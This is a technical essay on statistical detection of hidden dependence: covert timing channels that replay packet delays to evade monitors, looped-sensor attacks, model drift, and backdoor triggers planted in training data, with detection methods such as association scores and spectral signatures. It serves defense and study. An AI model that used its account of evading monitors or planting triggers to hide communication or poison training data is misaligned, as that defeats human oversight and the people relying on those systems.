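A sender can also hide a message in the timing of network packets, without changing their contents. Researchers call this a covert timing channel. The recipient reads the message from the delays between packets. Someone who controls a computer inside a company could use such a channel to get stolen passwords past a firewall that inspects the contents of every packet. The channel works the same way when the packets are encrypted, because encryption changes only their contents.

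As with photographs, nobody knows the full joint distribution of normal traffic, so a monitor has to compare each sample of delays with traffic recorded earlier. The simplest covert channels use a few fixed delays, which show up as spikes in the histogram. In 2006 Serdar Cabuk described a channel that keeps the histogram normal by replaying delays recorded from real traffic in an order determined by the message. Normal packets tend to arrive in bursts, so a short delay often follows another short delay. The replay channel loses this dependence because the message is unrelated to the bursts.

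Gianvecchio and Wang (2007), in *Detecting Covert Timing Channels*, proposed a check that measures how much each delay depends on the ones before it. Their extended study, *An Entropy-Based Approach to Detecting Covert Timing Channels*, compares it with three other tests on several channels. For each channel, they ran every test on 100 samples of covert traffic and 100 of normal university traffic, each 2,000 packets long. They set the alarm thresholds on separate training traffic, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 1%.

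### Two marginal tests and one joint test

For each delay length, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of delays shorter than that length in the sample and in the training traffic. Its score is the largest difference between the two shares. If 50% of delays in the training traffic are shorter than 0.1 seconds but 70% of those in the sample are, the score is at least 0.2.

The second test computes the entropy of the delays. It divides the possible delays into 65,536 ranges, or bins, each of which holds an equal share of the training traffic. With p for the share of the sample in each bin, the entropy is

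EN = −Σ p log₂ p

A sample of 2,000 delays can occupy at most 2,000 bins, so the highest possible score is log₂ 2,000, or about 10.97 bits. The score drops when many delays fall into the same narrow bins. Both tests are marginal checks, so shuffling the delays changes neither score.

The third test, corrected conditional entropy, does depend on the order. It uses only five bins, again with equal shares of the training traffic. Each delay becomes a digit from 1 to 5, and the sample becomes a string of 2,000 digits. The test then counts how often each pattern of m successive digits occurs and computes the entropy H(m) of the patterns. The conditional entropy is

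CE(m) = H(m) − H(m − 1)

which measures how uncertain the next digit is when the previous m − 1 digits are known. If the delays are independent, the previous digits do not help, and the true value is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. A perfectly repeating pattern would give zero.

Long patterns cause a problem. If a pattern of four digits occurs only once in the sample, only one digit ever follows it, so that digit looks perfectly predictable. With long enough patterns, even random delays get a conditional entropy of zero. The test therefore adds a correction,

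CCE(m) = CE(m) + u(m) × EN

where u(m) is the share of patterns of length m that occur only once, and EN is now the entropy of single digits over the five bins. As m grows, the first term falls and the second rises. The final score is the lowest value over all lengths.

The effect is easiest to see with 2,000 independent delays, each equally likely to fall into any bin. The following table gives the approximate expected values.

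| Pattern length m | Conditional entropy | Patterns seen once | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.31 | 0% | 2.31 |
| 3 | 2.29 | 0% | 2.29 |
| 4 | 2.12 | 4.1% | 2.22 |
| 5 | 1.36 | 52.8% | 2.58 |

There are 625 possible patterns of length four, so each occurs about three times on average. There are 3,125 of length five, too many for all of them to appear in the sample. The lowest corrected value is 2.22, at length four, so the test checks patterns of that length here. A larger sample would allow it to check longer ones.

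Gianvecchio and Wang chose the number of bins by experiment. They took 100 samples of web traffic, shuffled a copy of each, and tried between two and ten bins. With five to eight bins, the scores of the originals and the shuffled copies did not overlap, and they chose five because fewer bins allow longer patterns. Replayed traffic closely resembles shuffled traffic, so this choice is particularly well suited to detecting the replay channel.

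### What the tests detected

The table gives detection rates for three channels. It includes an older "regularity" test, which measures how much the spread of the delays changes between blocks of 100 packets.

| Test | Replay channel | Model-based channel | JitterBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| Regularity | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| First-order entropy | 2% | 55% | 100% |
| Corrected conditional entropy | 100% | 95% | 4% |

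For the replay channel, the two marginal tests did about as well as guessing. Their average scores for normal and replayed traffic were identical to three decimal places. Corrected conditional entropy averaged 1.96 for normal web traffic and 2.22 for replayed traffic, the value the calculation above gives for independent delays. The threshold was 2.16. The replayed scores had a standard deviation of only 0.012 and did not overlap with the normal scores, despite the small gap between the averages.

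The regularity test also uses the order of the packets, yet it detected only 4% of the replayed samples. Its scores for normal samples averaged 36 with a standard deviation of 37, because the variability of normal traffic changes a great deal over time and a single unusual block can raise a sample's score sharply. The test raises an alarm when a score is too low, and keeping false alarms at 1% required a threshold of 0.41, far below the replayed traffic's average score of 7.8. So a joint check is useful only if the relation it measures is reasonably stable in normal data.

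The model-based channel generates its delays from a curve fitted to normal traffic, and fits a new curve after every 100 packets. Its average conditional entropy was 1.16, lower than that of normal traffic. After a burst, the new curve produces mostly short delays for the next 100 packets. Real bursts are less uniform, so the channel's next delay is easier to predict. The channel therefore adds dependence between delays, unlike the replay channel, which loses it.

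A later study, *Investigating the efficiency of detection methods against network covert timing channels* (Faber, 2021), supports this explanation. Faber tested the same kind of channel without the repeated fitting, so each delay was independent of the previous ones, and the conditional entropy was too high.

When the type of channel isn't known in advance, a monitor needs both an upper and a lower threshold. The detection rates in the table use only the threshold that suits each channel. Using both thresholds for both entropy tests on web traffic could raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 3%, the sum of the rates Gianvecchio and Wang measured for the individual thresholds.

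JitterBug is a small device that sits between a keyboard and a computer and delays keystrokes slightly. In SSH, a type of encrypted remote login, each keystroke usually sends a packet, so the delays carry over to the network. The computer itself shows no sign of tampering. The experiment used a software version, which added at most 20 milliseconds and increased the average delay from 1.264 to 1.274 seconds.

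Since JitterBug works on real keystrokes, most of the dependence between delays remains. The conditional entropy test also misses the added time, because its five bins are too wide. The boundaries for SSH traffic were at 32, 88, 160 and 305 milliseconds, so a shift of 20 milliseconds seldom moves a delay into another bin. The first-order entropy test has much narrower bins and detected every sample.

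A joint distribution determines its marginals, so in theory a joint check could detect everything that a marginal check can. But limited data force the joint check to use coarse bins, because with 65,536 bins per delay, even pairs of delays would have more than four billion possible combinations. Gianvecchio and Wang therefore recommend running both entropy tests together.

### How much traffic the tests need

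The conditional entropy test detected the replay channel almost every time in samples of more than 700 delays, but its detection rate fell quickly in smaller samples. Each replayed delay carries one bit, so 700 delays can transmit fewer than 90 characters, which is still enough for several passwords. For the model-based channel, the detection rate fell from 100% with 2,200 delays to 27% with 500. The first-order entropy test needed about 1,600 delays to detect JitterBug.

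Collecting a sample takes much longer than scoring it. At 0.35 seconds per packet, the average delay in the model fitted to web traffic, collecting 2,000 packets takes about 12 minutes. In the SSH traffic it takes about 42 minutes. Scoring a sample of 2,000 delays with patterns of up to ten delays took 16 milliseconds on a desktop computer of the time, and the running time and memory use grow in proportion to the sample size and the pattern length.

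The test works only if normal delays depend on one another. If they are independent, replaying them in random order changes nothing, just as randomly rearranging independent cover elements is undetectable in steganography. Gianvecchio and Wang point out that an existing security proof also covers the replay channel for such traffic, if the message is encrypted to look random. Even when delays depend on one another, an adaptive adversary can try to reproduce the statistics the monitor uses. Walls (2009) showed in *LIQUID* that a channel can also pass the entropy tests.

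### Detection on other networks

Faber's thesis evaluated 18 detection methods on eight channels, using web and SSH traffic from a university building in Delft and simulated jitter, the random variation in how long packets take to cross a network. First-order entropy did extremely well against the simplest channel without jitter. With one millisecond of jitter, the smallest amount tested, its detection rate fell to zero on that channel and all the others.

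This raises doubts about the perfect score against JitterBug. In the original experiment, the monitor was only four network hops from the sender, with a round-trip time of 0.3 milliseconds. Gianvecchio and Wang acknowledge that the device's millisecond precision could create a detectable pattern when network delays are this small. Jitter would blur such a pattern.

Jitter hardly affected conditional entropy, because a change of a few milliseconds rarely moves a delay into a different one of the five bins. In Faber's tests, conditional entropy worked well against channels based on traffic models, but much less well against some variants of them. In SSH traffic it also did well against JitterBug, which it had previously failed to detect, though Faber included versions of the device that add up to 100 milliseconds. It also did well against a channel that adds a fixed delay to a packet for each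 1 bit in the message. It produced no notable results for the other channels, including the replay channel, so the 100% detection rate for replayed delays did not carry over to this traffic.

Another joint check, the Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon test, did detect the replay channel in Faber's SSH traffic. The test ranks the delays from two successive stretches of traffic to see whether they plausibly come from the same distribution. Normal traffic changes as people start and stop tasks, so successive stretches usually differ. Replayed delays all come from the same pool, so successive stretches look too much alike.

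None of the methods worked well against every channel, and Faber concludes that current methods are probably not sufficient for real networks. False alarms are part of the problem. The web traffic in the study contained about 2.9 million usable delays per working day, enough for around 1,450 samples of 2,000 delays each. A false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 15 false alarms a day for one building.

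Normal traffic is also very diverse. *Analytic Study of Features for the Detection of Covert Timing Channels* (Iglesias Vázquez, Annessi and Zseby, 2017) compared ten covert channels with traffic from an internet backbone. Covert traffic often had unusual histograms, but they were not distinctive enough to separate it clearly from normal traffic. The two were easier to tell apart by the relations between several features, including the number of distinct delays, the share of the most common delay, and how well the sequence can be compressed.

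### Recent detectors

Newer detectors learn the relevant relations from examples. *A Deep Learning Framework for Covert Timing Channel Detection* (Al-Eidi, 2026) converts each sequence of delays into two images and trains a neural network to classify them. One image shows how the delays at every pair of positions relate to each other. The other is based on how often a delay in one range follows a delay in another range, so it contains the kind of conditional frequencies that corrected conditional entropy reduces to a single number.

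The data consisted of 3,000 normal and 3,000 covert sequences. The reported accuracy was 96.8% with both images, 93.5% with the transition image alone, and 81.3% for an entropy-based detector. However, the channel encoded a one as a 20-millisecond delay and a zero as a delay of 10 milliseconds or less. This changes the histogram, so the experiment does not measure how well the network would detect normal delays in an unusual order.

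The figures are also inconsistent. In the paper's comparison with the single-image versions, the combined detector classifies only 680 or 700 of the 1,200 test sequences correctly, less than 60%. Even if the headline accuracy is right, the precision and detection rate reported with it imply a false-alarm rate of almost 3%. If one sequence in a thousand were covert, only about one alarm in 30 would be genuine. Al-Eidi describes the work as a baseline and says it needs further testing on other networks and unfamiliar channels.

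*LinguTimeX a Framework for Multilingual CTC Detection* (Darwish, Al-Eidi and colleagues, 2026) combines timing with features of the hidden text, which was in English, Arabic and Chinese. The best models reached F1 scores of 88% to 90%. The F1 score combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. Randomly changing the timing by up to 15 milliseconds lowered the score by 12% for English and by less than 5% for the other two languages. This study also used the channel with delays of 10 and 20 milliseconds, so neither study shows whether neural networks have improved detection of the replay channel.

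### Byte frequencies and byte sequences

The distinction between frequencies and order also applies to packet contents. A packet is a sequence of bytes, each with one of 256 values. PAYL, a detector that Ke Wang and Salvatore Stolfo presented in 2004, learns how often each value normally occurs in packets of a given length sent to a given service. It raises an alarm when the frequencies in a new packet differ too much from the normal ones. This can reveal an attack that sends machine code where the service normally receives text.

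Byte frequencies are marginal statistics, so they do not depend on the order of the bytes. The web request "GET /index.html" and its reversal, "lmth.xedni/ TEG", contain the same bytes. An attack whose byte frequencies match those of normal traffic therefore passes a byte-frequency check, however strange its byte sequences are.

Anagram, which Wang, Janak Parekh and Stolfo presented in 2006, records sequences of consecutive bytes instead. Its score for a packet is the share of sequences that never occurred in the training traffic. The request above contains 11 overlapping sequences of five bytes. If a detector were trained on that request alone, none of these sequences would be new to it, but all 11 in the reversed version would be. Wang, Parekh and Stolfo reported that Anagram also detects attacks that blend in with normal byte frequencies, with few false alarms.

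Checking byte sequences takes more memory and training data than checking byte frequencies. A table of byte frequencies has 256 entries, but there are more than a trillion possible sequences of five bytes. Anagram saves space by recording only whether a sequence has occurred, not how often. It uses a Bloom filter, a compact table in which a lookup always finds a stored sequence but occasionally matches a new one by mistake. Limiting false matches to 1% of new sequences takes about 9.6 bits per stored sequence, or roughly 12 megabytes for ten million.

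Training takes longer because rare but harmless sequences count as suspicious until they appear in the training traffic. That traffic also has to be cleaner. One attack packet among a million normal ones barely changes the average byte frequencies, but it adds all its sequences to the list of normal sequences. Anagram therefore also uses a collection of known malicious content during training. Both detectors read packet contents, so they work on encrypted connections only where the monitor has access to the decrypted data.

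## Sensor data: normal channels with a broken relation between them

Industrial plants use sensors to measure vibration, temperature, pressure and gas concentrations. A monitor usually compares each sensor's readings with that sensor's own history. In a looped-sensor attack, a compromised sensor replays its earlier readings, such as yesterday's. The replayed readings have a normal average, spread and histogram, and they are in the right order, but they no longer fit the readings from neighboring sensors. If a pump stops at noon, the other vibration sensors on it drop to zero while the looped one still shows yesterday's vibrations.

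Kulinski and colleagues built a test that detects this mismatch and also identifies the sensor responsible.

### Testing each sensor given all the others

The test compares a reference set of readings from normal operation, with distribution p, to a recent set with distribution q. Write x_j for the reading of sensor j and "rest" for the readings of all other sensors at the same moment. The null hypothesis for sensor j is

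q(x_j | rest) = p(x_j | rest) for every combination of the other readings

In words, the other sensors predict sensor j just as they did before. The alternative is that the two conditional distributions differ for at least one combination. To measure the difference, Kulinski and colleagues use the expected conditional distance,

γ_j = E[ φ( p(x_j | rest), q(x_j | rest) ) ]

where φ is a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and E is the average over the other sensors' readings. To find out how large γ_j becomes by chance, they pool the two sets, repeatedly draw two random samples from the pool, and compute γ_j for each pair. With 25 sensors and a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, each sensor gets a threshold that chance exceeds 0.2% of the time.

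The conditional distributions are unknown, so the researchers tried three ways to estimate the distance between them. The first, a nearest-neighbor method, takes a given moment and finds the moments in each set that are most similar to it on the other sensors. It then uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare sensor j's values at those moments between the sets. This requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but with 24 other sensors, even the most similar moments may not be very similar.

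The second method fits a density model, here a multivariate Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions), to each set. The model directly gives each sensor's conditional distribution. For each sensor, the method then draws 1,000 values from each of the two conditional distributions and uses the same statistic to compare the two samples.

The third method uses the same models but compares the gradients of their log densities. The logarithm of a joint density splits into two terms:

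log p(x) = log p(x_j | rest) + log p(rest)

The second term does not contain x_j, so its derivative with respect to x_j is zero. The j-th component of the gradient of the joint log density therefore equals the derivative of the conditional log density of sensor j. Standard software computes the whole gradient, and so covers all sensors, with one forward and one backward pass through the model. For a neural density model, the alternative is to evaluate the density on a grid of values for each sensor, which takes 2,500 evaluations per moment for 25 sensors with 100 grid points each.

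For two Gaussian sensors with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the gradient for the first sensor is −(x₁ − ρx₂)/(1 − ρ²), which is proportional to the gap between its reading and the value predicted from the second sensor. After looping, the second reading no longer helps predict the first, and the gradient is −x₁. The test averages the squared difference between these two expressions. This average is the same for both sensors, so the monitor can detect that their relation has broken but needs more sensors or other information to identify which one is compromised.

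### How many readings a test needs

A looped sensor keeps its own distribution but becomes independent of the others. The KL divergence of the normal data from the looped data is therefore the mutual information I between that sensor and the rest. If the false-alarm rate is fixed and the readings are independent over time, the lowest miss rate that any test can reach after n readings falls roughly as

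exp(−nI)

with I in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For two Gaussian sensors, I = −½ ln(1 − ρ²), which is 0.144 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.005 at a correlation of 0.1. By this formula, a miss rate of 1% takes about 32 readings at the higher correlation and about 920 at the lower one.

The formula gives only the long-run rate and omits terms that matter in small samples. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the best possible test needs about 51 readings for the stronger correlation and 1,560 for the weaker one. In either calculation, a correlation one-fifth as large requires about 30 times as much data. If the sensors are independent, I is zero and looping one of them does not change the joint distribution, so a joint check is no better than a marginal one, however long it runs.

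These figures also assume that both distributions are known exactly. In practice the monitor has to estimate them, which takes many more readings. In one simulation, Kulinski and colleagues moved a window over a stream from 25 sensors, all directly related to one another, and compromised one sensor. The gradient test detected 13% of the attacked windows when a window held 200 readings, 82% with 400 readings and all with 800 or more. Longer windows also increased the share of false alarms. The researchers suggest 500 readings as a starting point.

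### Detection and localization

The main simulation used fixed values for the mutual information between the middle sensor and the other 24. The readings clustered at both ends of their range, so the Gaussian model was wrong about the shape of every sensor's distribution. The table shows how often each method both detected an attack on one unknown sensor and correctly identified that sensor, averaged over four patterns of dependence.

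| Mutual information | Gradient | Density model with Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Nearest neighbors | Each sensor separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96% | 87% | 82% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 86% | 73% | 70% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 55% | 46% | 52% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 13% | 10% | 36% | 0% |
| Seconds per test | 0.04 | 1.41 | 2.25 | 0.20 |

If these values are in nats, the highest corresponds to a correlation of 0.57 between two Gaussian sensors, and the lowest to a correlation of 0.14. Fewer than half of the nearest-neighbor method's alarms were correct in the hardest case, although it appears to do best there. The gradient test was more than 30 times as fast as the other test based on a density model. It was also faster than the marginal check, so a joint check doesn't have to take more computing time.

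When the adversary controls several sensors, the attack is easier to detect but harder to localize. With all sensors directly related and a mutual information of 0.2, the gradient test detected nearly every attack on two to five sensors. The share of flagged sensors that were compromised fell from 75% with two compromised sensors to 58% with five. The researchers gave the test an advantage by specifying how many sensors to flag.

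They also used three real data sets: energy use and room conditions in a house, gas sensors in a home, and daily COVID-19 deaths in ten parts of the United States. To imitate looping, they shuffled one column of the recent data. They tested the data in their original order and with the order of the time points shuffled, which keeps the relations between columns but removes gradual changes over time. The next table gives the results for a Gaussian model and a neural density model.

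| Data | Order of moments | Gaussian: detected | Gaussian: right column | Neural: detected | Neural: right column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Shuffled | 96% | 96% | 94% | 77% |
| Energy | Original | 9% | 1% | 63% | 4% |
| Gas | Shuffled | 100% | 75% | 100% | 70% |
| Gas | Original | 2% | 2% | 5% | 2% |
| COVID-19 | Shuffled | 83% | 45% | 66% | 31% |
| COVID-19 | Original | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

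The test failed on data in their original order. Houses warm up and epidemics grow, so two successive stretches of normal data already differ. With the ordinary threshold, the test raised an alarm every time, whether or not there was an attack. A threshold set by comparing successive stretches of clean data, as in the table, was too high to separate the attacks from these natural changes. The 63% for energy data is hardly better than guessing, because the share of correct alarms implies a false-alarm rate of about 51%. Even on shuffled data, the Gaussian version raised an alarm in roughly 30% of the clean cases, against a target of 5%.

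*Feature Shift Localization Network* (Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues, 2025) confirms the contrast between marginal and conditional tests on a wider range of data. Its benchmark includes two manipulations that leave every column's distribution intact. One shuffles each affected column separately. The other applies the same shuffle to all affected columns, so they still fit one another but not the rest of the table, as when an adversary replays several sensors' readings from the same day. Methods that test one column at a time failed completely on both manipulations, while the conditional tests of Kulinski and colleagues succeeded.

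Barrabés and colleagues also trained a neural network on about 1,350 data sets with artificial changes to localize changes in new data without further training. Given only marginal statistics, the network reached an F1 score of 0.71. Adding components that capture relations between columns raised this to 0.89 with the same training time. On a medical data set with 1,227 columns, the network took 2 minutes, while the most accurate earlier method took up to 13 hours. The researchers assume that, without the manipulation, the two data sets would have the same distribution, so the benchmark does not show whether the network could distinguish an attack from natural changes over time.

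### Dependence between successive readings

A compromised sensor can also break the normal relation between its own successive readings. Marelli and colleagues studied this with forecast errors that normally behave like independent draws from a bell curve. Many monitors check only that the errors are the right size and uncorrelated. The researchers constructed two attacks to show why these checks are not enough.

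In the first attack, each error still follows the bell curve and no two errors are correlated, but their sizes depend on one another. A large error tends to follow another large error, while the signs are random. Correlation averages the product of two errors, and the random signs make positive and negative products cancel out. If one squares the errors first, the signs disappear and the dependence becomes visible. In the simulated version, the squares of successive errors have a correlation of 0.5. (The published formula multiplies the errors by 0 or 1 at random, but the properties that the paper derives require −1 or 1.)

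The second attack shows up only in runs of three errors. It works like the exclusive-or table, with signs in place of bits. In every second group of three successive errors, the product is never negative, although any two of the errors are independent. Among 100 overlapping groups of three, about 75 have a positive product under the attack, compared with about 50 normally (with a standard deviation of 5).

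Marelli and colleagues' own test does not require specifying in advance which relation to check. It treats each block of three successive errors as a point in three-dimensional space and chooses 100 reference points. For each reference point, it computes the share of recent blocks in which all three errors are at or below the point's coordinates. In normal data, the expected share is the product of three bell-curve probabilities. At the point (0, 0, 0) it is 1/8, because each error is negative half the time. The second attack halves this share to 1/16, since three negative errors have a negative product. The share of blocks in which any given pair of errors is negative stays at 1/4.

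The test then combines the differences into one score,

v = T (u − u*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (u − u*)

where T is the number of blocks, u lists the observed shares and u* the expected ones. The matrix Σ corrects for the fact that the shares vary together, partly because overlapping blocks have readings in common. In normal operation and with many blocks, v follows a chi-squared distribution with 100 degrees of freedom, and this gives the threshold for any desired false-alarm rate.

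In the simulation, each attack began at reading 25,000, and the test used the most recent 100 blocks. The check on the size of single errors missed both attacks, and only the block test detected the second. The paper plots the scores over time but gives no detection or false-alarm rates. The chi-squared threshold may also be inaccurate because there were only as many reference points as blocks. A longer window makes the test more sensitive but slower to react, so the researchers suggest running a short and a long window in parallel.

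Longer blocks would reveal more complicated dependence, but some alterations cannot be detected at any block length. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples* (Smirnov, 2024) considers an adversary who sees independent draws from a standard bell curve and can move each one up or down by a fixed amount. Smirnov gives a formula for the share of values the adversary must leave unchanged so that no test can distinguish the altered sample from a fresh one. That share is about 37% for shifts of two standard deviations and only 0.9% for shifts of one. Shifts chosen without seeing the data would increase the spread of the values, which is easy to detect. Smirnov's problem has no other sensors to compare with. In a plant, the same alteration would weaken the sensor's relation to its neighbors, which a test of each sensor given the others could detect.

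### Drift between inputs and outcomes

Barrabés and colleagues note that the same kind of test can include an outcome as one more column. This matters when monitoring a deployed machine-learning model for "drift", a change in the data since training. Suppose a bank makes half its loans to salaried people, 4% of whom default, and half to self-employed people, 16% of whom default. If the two rates swap, the mix of applicants stays the same and the overall default rate stays at 10%. The model's predictions also stay the same, because they depend only on the applicants, so they are now too low for salaried people and too high for self-employed people.

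*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) defines this case as real drift, a change in how outcomes depend on inputs while the distribution of the inputs stays the same. In virtual drift, the distribution of the inputs changes but the relation does not. Without the actual outcomes, a monitor can detect only virtual drift or a mixture of the two. This limit is stricter than the one for the looped sensor, where the monitor already has all the readings and only has to compare them.

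Outcomes arrive after 30 to 180 days in fraud detection and after 12 to 36 months in consumer credit, according to Solozobov (2026) in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*. Solozobov artificially changed the outcomes in a data set of 1.37 million loans without changing the applicants. Four monitors of inputs and predictions showed a difference of exactly zero in every period. This result was certain in advance because none of the four uses outcomes, so it illustrates the limit but does not show how often such drift occurs. In fraud, someone may cause the drift deliberately. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes fraudsters who change their methods but keep the distribution of the inputs intact, so detectors that don't use outcomes cannot detect the change.

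*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) reports a partly similar change in an algorithm in real use. The US Veterans Health Administration uses it to predict which of more than five million patients will go to hospital or die within 90 days. The average predicted risk stayed between 3.7% and 3.9% from 2016 to 2020, starting and ending at 3.7%, while the actual rate fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. Among patients in the top tenth of predicted risk, the share who went to hospital or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which corresponds to about 18,000 additional false positives.

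Monitoring the average prediction would have missed this, and so would monitoring how many patients the algorithm flags, because it always flags the top tenth. Comparing predictions with outcomes reveals the problem as soon as the outcomes are known. This is not a pure case of real drift, because the overall outcome rate changed, and so did 19 of the inputs, mostly during the pandemic. Monitoring each input could therefore have detected changes, but it could not have shown whether the predictions had become worse. When the researchers retrained the algorithm without the inputs they had linked to the drift, its performance declined just as much.

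Once outcomes are available, a monitor can test inputs and outcomes together. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes first testing whether the overall outcome rate has changed and, if it has not, running this joint test. A monitor can also compare inputs over time, separately for patients with and without the outcome. In the bank example, the share of self-employed people among defaulters would fall from 80% to 20%. This comparison needs enough cases in each group, which take longer to collect when the outcome is rare.

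Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, split a drop in performance into two parts. The first comes from the new mix of inputs, and they calculate it by applying the old error rate for each kind of input to that mix. The rest comes from the changed relation between inputs and outcomes. They then test whether either part has seriously harmed any subgroup above a minimum size, because an average can hide that harm.

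A monitor that checks only the relation between channels can miss changes in the channels themselves. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Conformal Blindness*, studied a monitor that scores each outcome by how probable it is given the input, and raises an alarm when the scores no longer look like earlier ones. In a simulation with two Gaussian quantities and a correlation of 0.5, the monitor reacted very strongly when both averages rose by two standard deviations. It did not react when the input rose by 20 standard deviations and the outcome by 10, because a correlation of 0.5 predicts that ratio. The old and new data formed two completely separate clusters, but the model's predictions remained as accurate as before. *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026) extends the result to monitors with any fixed score, and demonstrates it with handwritten letters that pass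 a monitor for digits.

The KL divergence between old and new data is the divergence of the inputs plus the average divergence of the outcomes given the inputs. An input monitor can detect only the first part, and the monitor in Hallberg Szabadváry's example can detect only the second. Adding a score for each case's distance from the usual averages made the large shift detectable. Hallberg Szabadváry also considers running several monitors side by side, but the Bonferroni correction this requires makes small changes harder to detect.

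## Training data with a hidden trigger

In the bank example, the relation between applicants and defaults changed after the bank had trained its model. An adversary can also plant a false relation in the training data so that the model learns it from the start, which researchers call data poisoning. To create a trigger, the adversary adds or changes examples so that a chosen phrase always comes with a chosen label or response. The resulting model has a "backdoor" and works normally until the phrase appears in its input. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes this as a conditional instruction that the model has learned.

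The trigger phrase and the target label can both look ordinary. In *SCOUT*, Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025) tested a trigger that pushes a diagnostic model toward hypertension whenever a case description contains the word "fever". The word and the diagnosis are both common in medical data, and only their pairing is unusual.

### A phrase that always has the same label

Suppose 100,000 training examples are labeled A or B, in equal numbers. A certain phrase occurs in 200 of them, always with label A. By chance, only about 100 would have that label. The adversary keeps the totals equal by changing 100 other labels from A to B.

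| | Label A | Label B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the phrase | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Without the phrase | 49,800 | 50,000 | 99,800 |
| Total | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |

A filter that checks examples one at a time can detect clumsy wording or a label that contradicts the text. It misses that the trigger phrase always appears with label A, because that label is unremarkable in any one example. A vocabulary filter counts phrases, so it raises an alarm only if 200 occurrences are unusual for this phrase. A check on label balance finds 50,000 examples of each label, so it raises no alarm.

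A joint check counts the labels among the examples that contain the phrase. If the phrase and label were unrelated, about 100 of these 200 examples would have label A, with a standard deviation of 7.1. All 200 have label A, which is about 14 standard deviations higher. The mutual information between phrase and label is only 0.002 bits per example, because 99.8% of the examples do not contain the phrase. Over the whole data set, this adds up to about 200 bits, as much evidence against chance as 200 heads in a row from a coin.

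### Searching for an unknown trigger

The defender usually doesn't know which phrase to check. A harmless phrase that occurs n times has label A every time with probability 1/2ⁿ. If there are a million candidate phrases and the whole search is allowed a 5% false-alarm rate, the Bonferroni correction requires 1/2ⁿ to be below one in 20 million, so the phrase must occur at least 25 times. If the defender doesn't know the target label either, it must occur at least 26 times.

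The trigger can also be a combination of two phrases. If each phrase occurs 5,000 times and the two occur together 44 times, always with label A, each phrase has only about 22 more A labels than expected. This is less than the standard deviation of 35, so a check on single phrases finds nothing. A check on pairs can detect the combination, but for a million phrases it would have to cover about 500 billion pairs.

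| Trigger | Candidates | One-sided occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| One phrase | 1 million | 25 |
| Two phrases | 500 billion | 44 |
| Three phrases | 170 quadrillion | 62 |

Each additional phrase requires only 18 or 19 more occurrences, but it multiplies the number of candidates by several hundred thousand. Computing is therefore a bigger obstacle than data. A program can skip pairs that never occur together, which helps a lot with short texts. But a document with 1,000 different phrases contains about 500,000 pairs, so 100,000 such documents require about 50 billion counts.

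### Association scores

He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, built a filter on this kind of count. For each word and label, they compute

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where n is the number of examples that contain the word, p̂ is the share of those examples with the label, and p₀ is the label's share of the whole data set. For the phrase in the table above, z is 14.1. *BITE* (2022) uses the same score to measure how likely a model is to learn a word as a sign of a label. An effective trigger word therefore tends to have a high score.

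Many harmless words also have high scores. "Awful" occurs mostly in negative film reviews, and with enough reviews this is far beyond chance, so a test of statistical significance alone would flag much of the ordinary vocabulary. He and colleagues instead look for words whose scores are about 18 standard deviations or more from the average score of all words. They then remove every example that contains such a word together with the associated label. For triggers that are sentence structures, they compute the same score for grammatical patterns. The method needs neither a trained model nor a set of clean examples.

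*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) points out that the method needs labels, which limits it to classification. A chatbot's training data consist of prompts and free-form responses, so a defender would have to look for associations between phrases in the prompts and phrases in the responses. A million of each would form a trillion pairs. The method also needs a feature to count, so it doesn't help against traits that a model picks up without a trigger.

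### Spectral signatures

The second family of joint checks compares the model's internal representations of the examples. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) train a network on the suspect data. For each example with a given label, they then record the network's representation R(x), a long list of numbers from one of the last layers. A backdoored network relies heavily on the trigger, so the representations of the poisoned examples shift in a common direction.

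To find this direction, the method subtracts the average representation R̄ from each R(x) and computes the direction v in which the results vary most. The outlier score of an example is

τ = [(R(x) − R̄) · v]²

The method removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the network on the rest. It removes 1.5 times the maximum number of poisoned examples the defender expects.

Tran and colleagues proved that this separates the two groups if

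‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where the two μ are the groups' average representations, ε is the poisoned share, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. If 5% of the examples are poisoned, the averages have to be about 11σ apart. If 1% are, they have to be more than 24σ apart. A small group contributes little to the overall variance, so it has to be further away to determine the direction v. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the researchers did not try to find the smallest possible constant.

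They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. With as few as 250 poisoned images, the network misclassified about 90% of the test images that contained the trigger, such as a single changed pixel. In one experiment, they added airplanes with a trigger pixel to the bird images. The length of the average representation rose only from 78.75 to 78.86, while the measure of variation along the main direction rose from 1,194 to 1,613. The lengths of individual representations also did not separate poisoned images from clean ones well. Removing the outliers and retraining brought the misclassification rate for triggered images to within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

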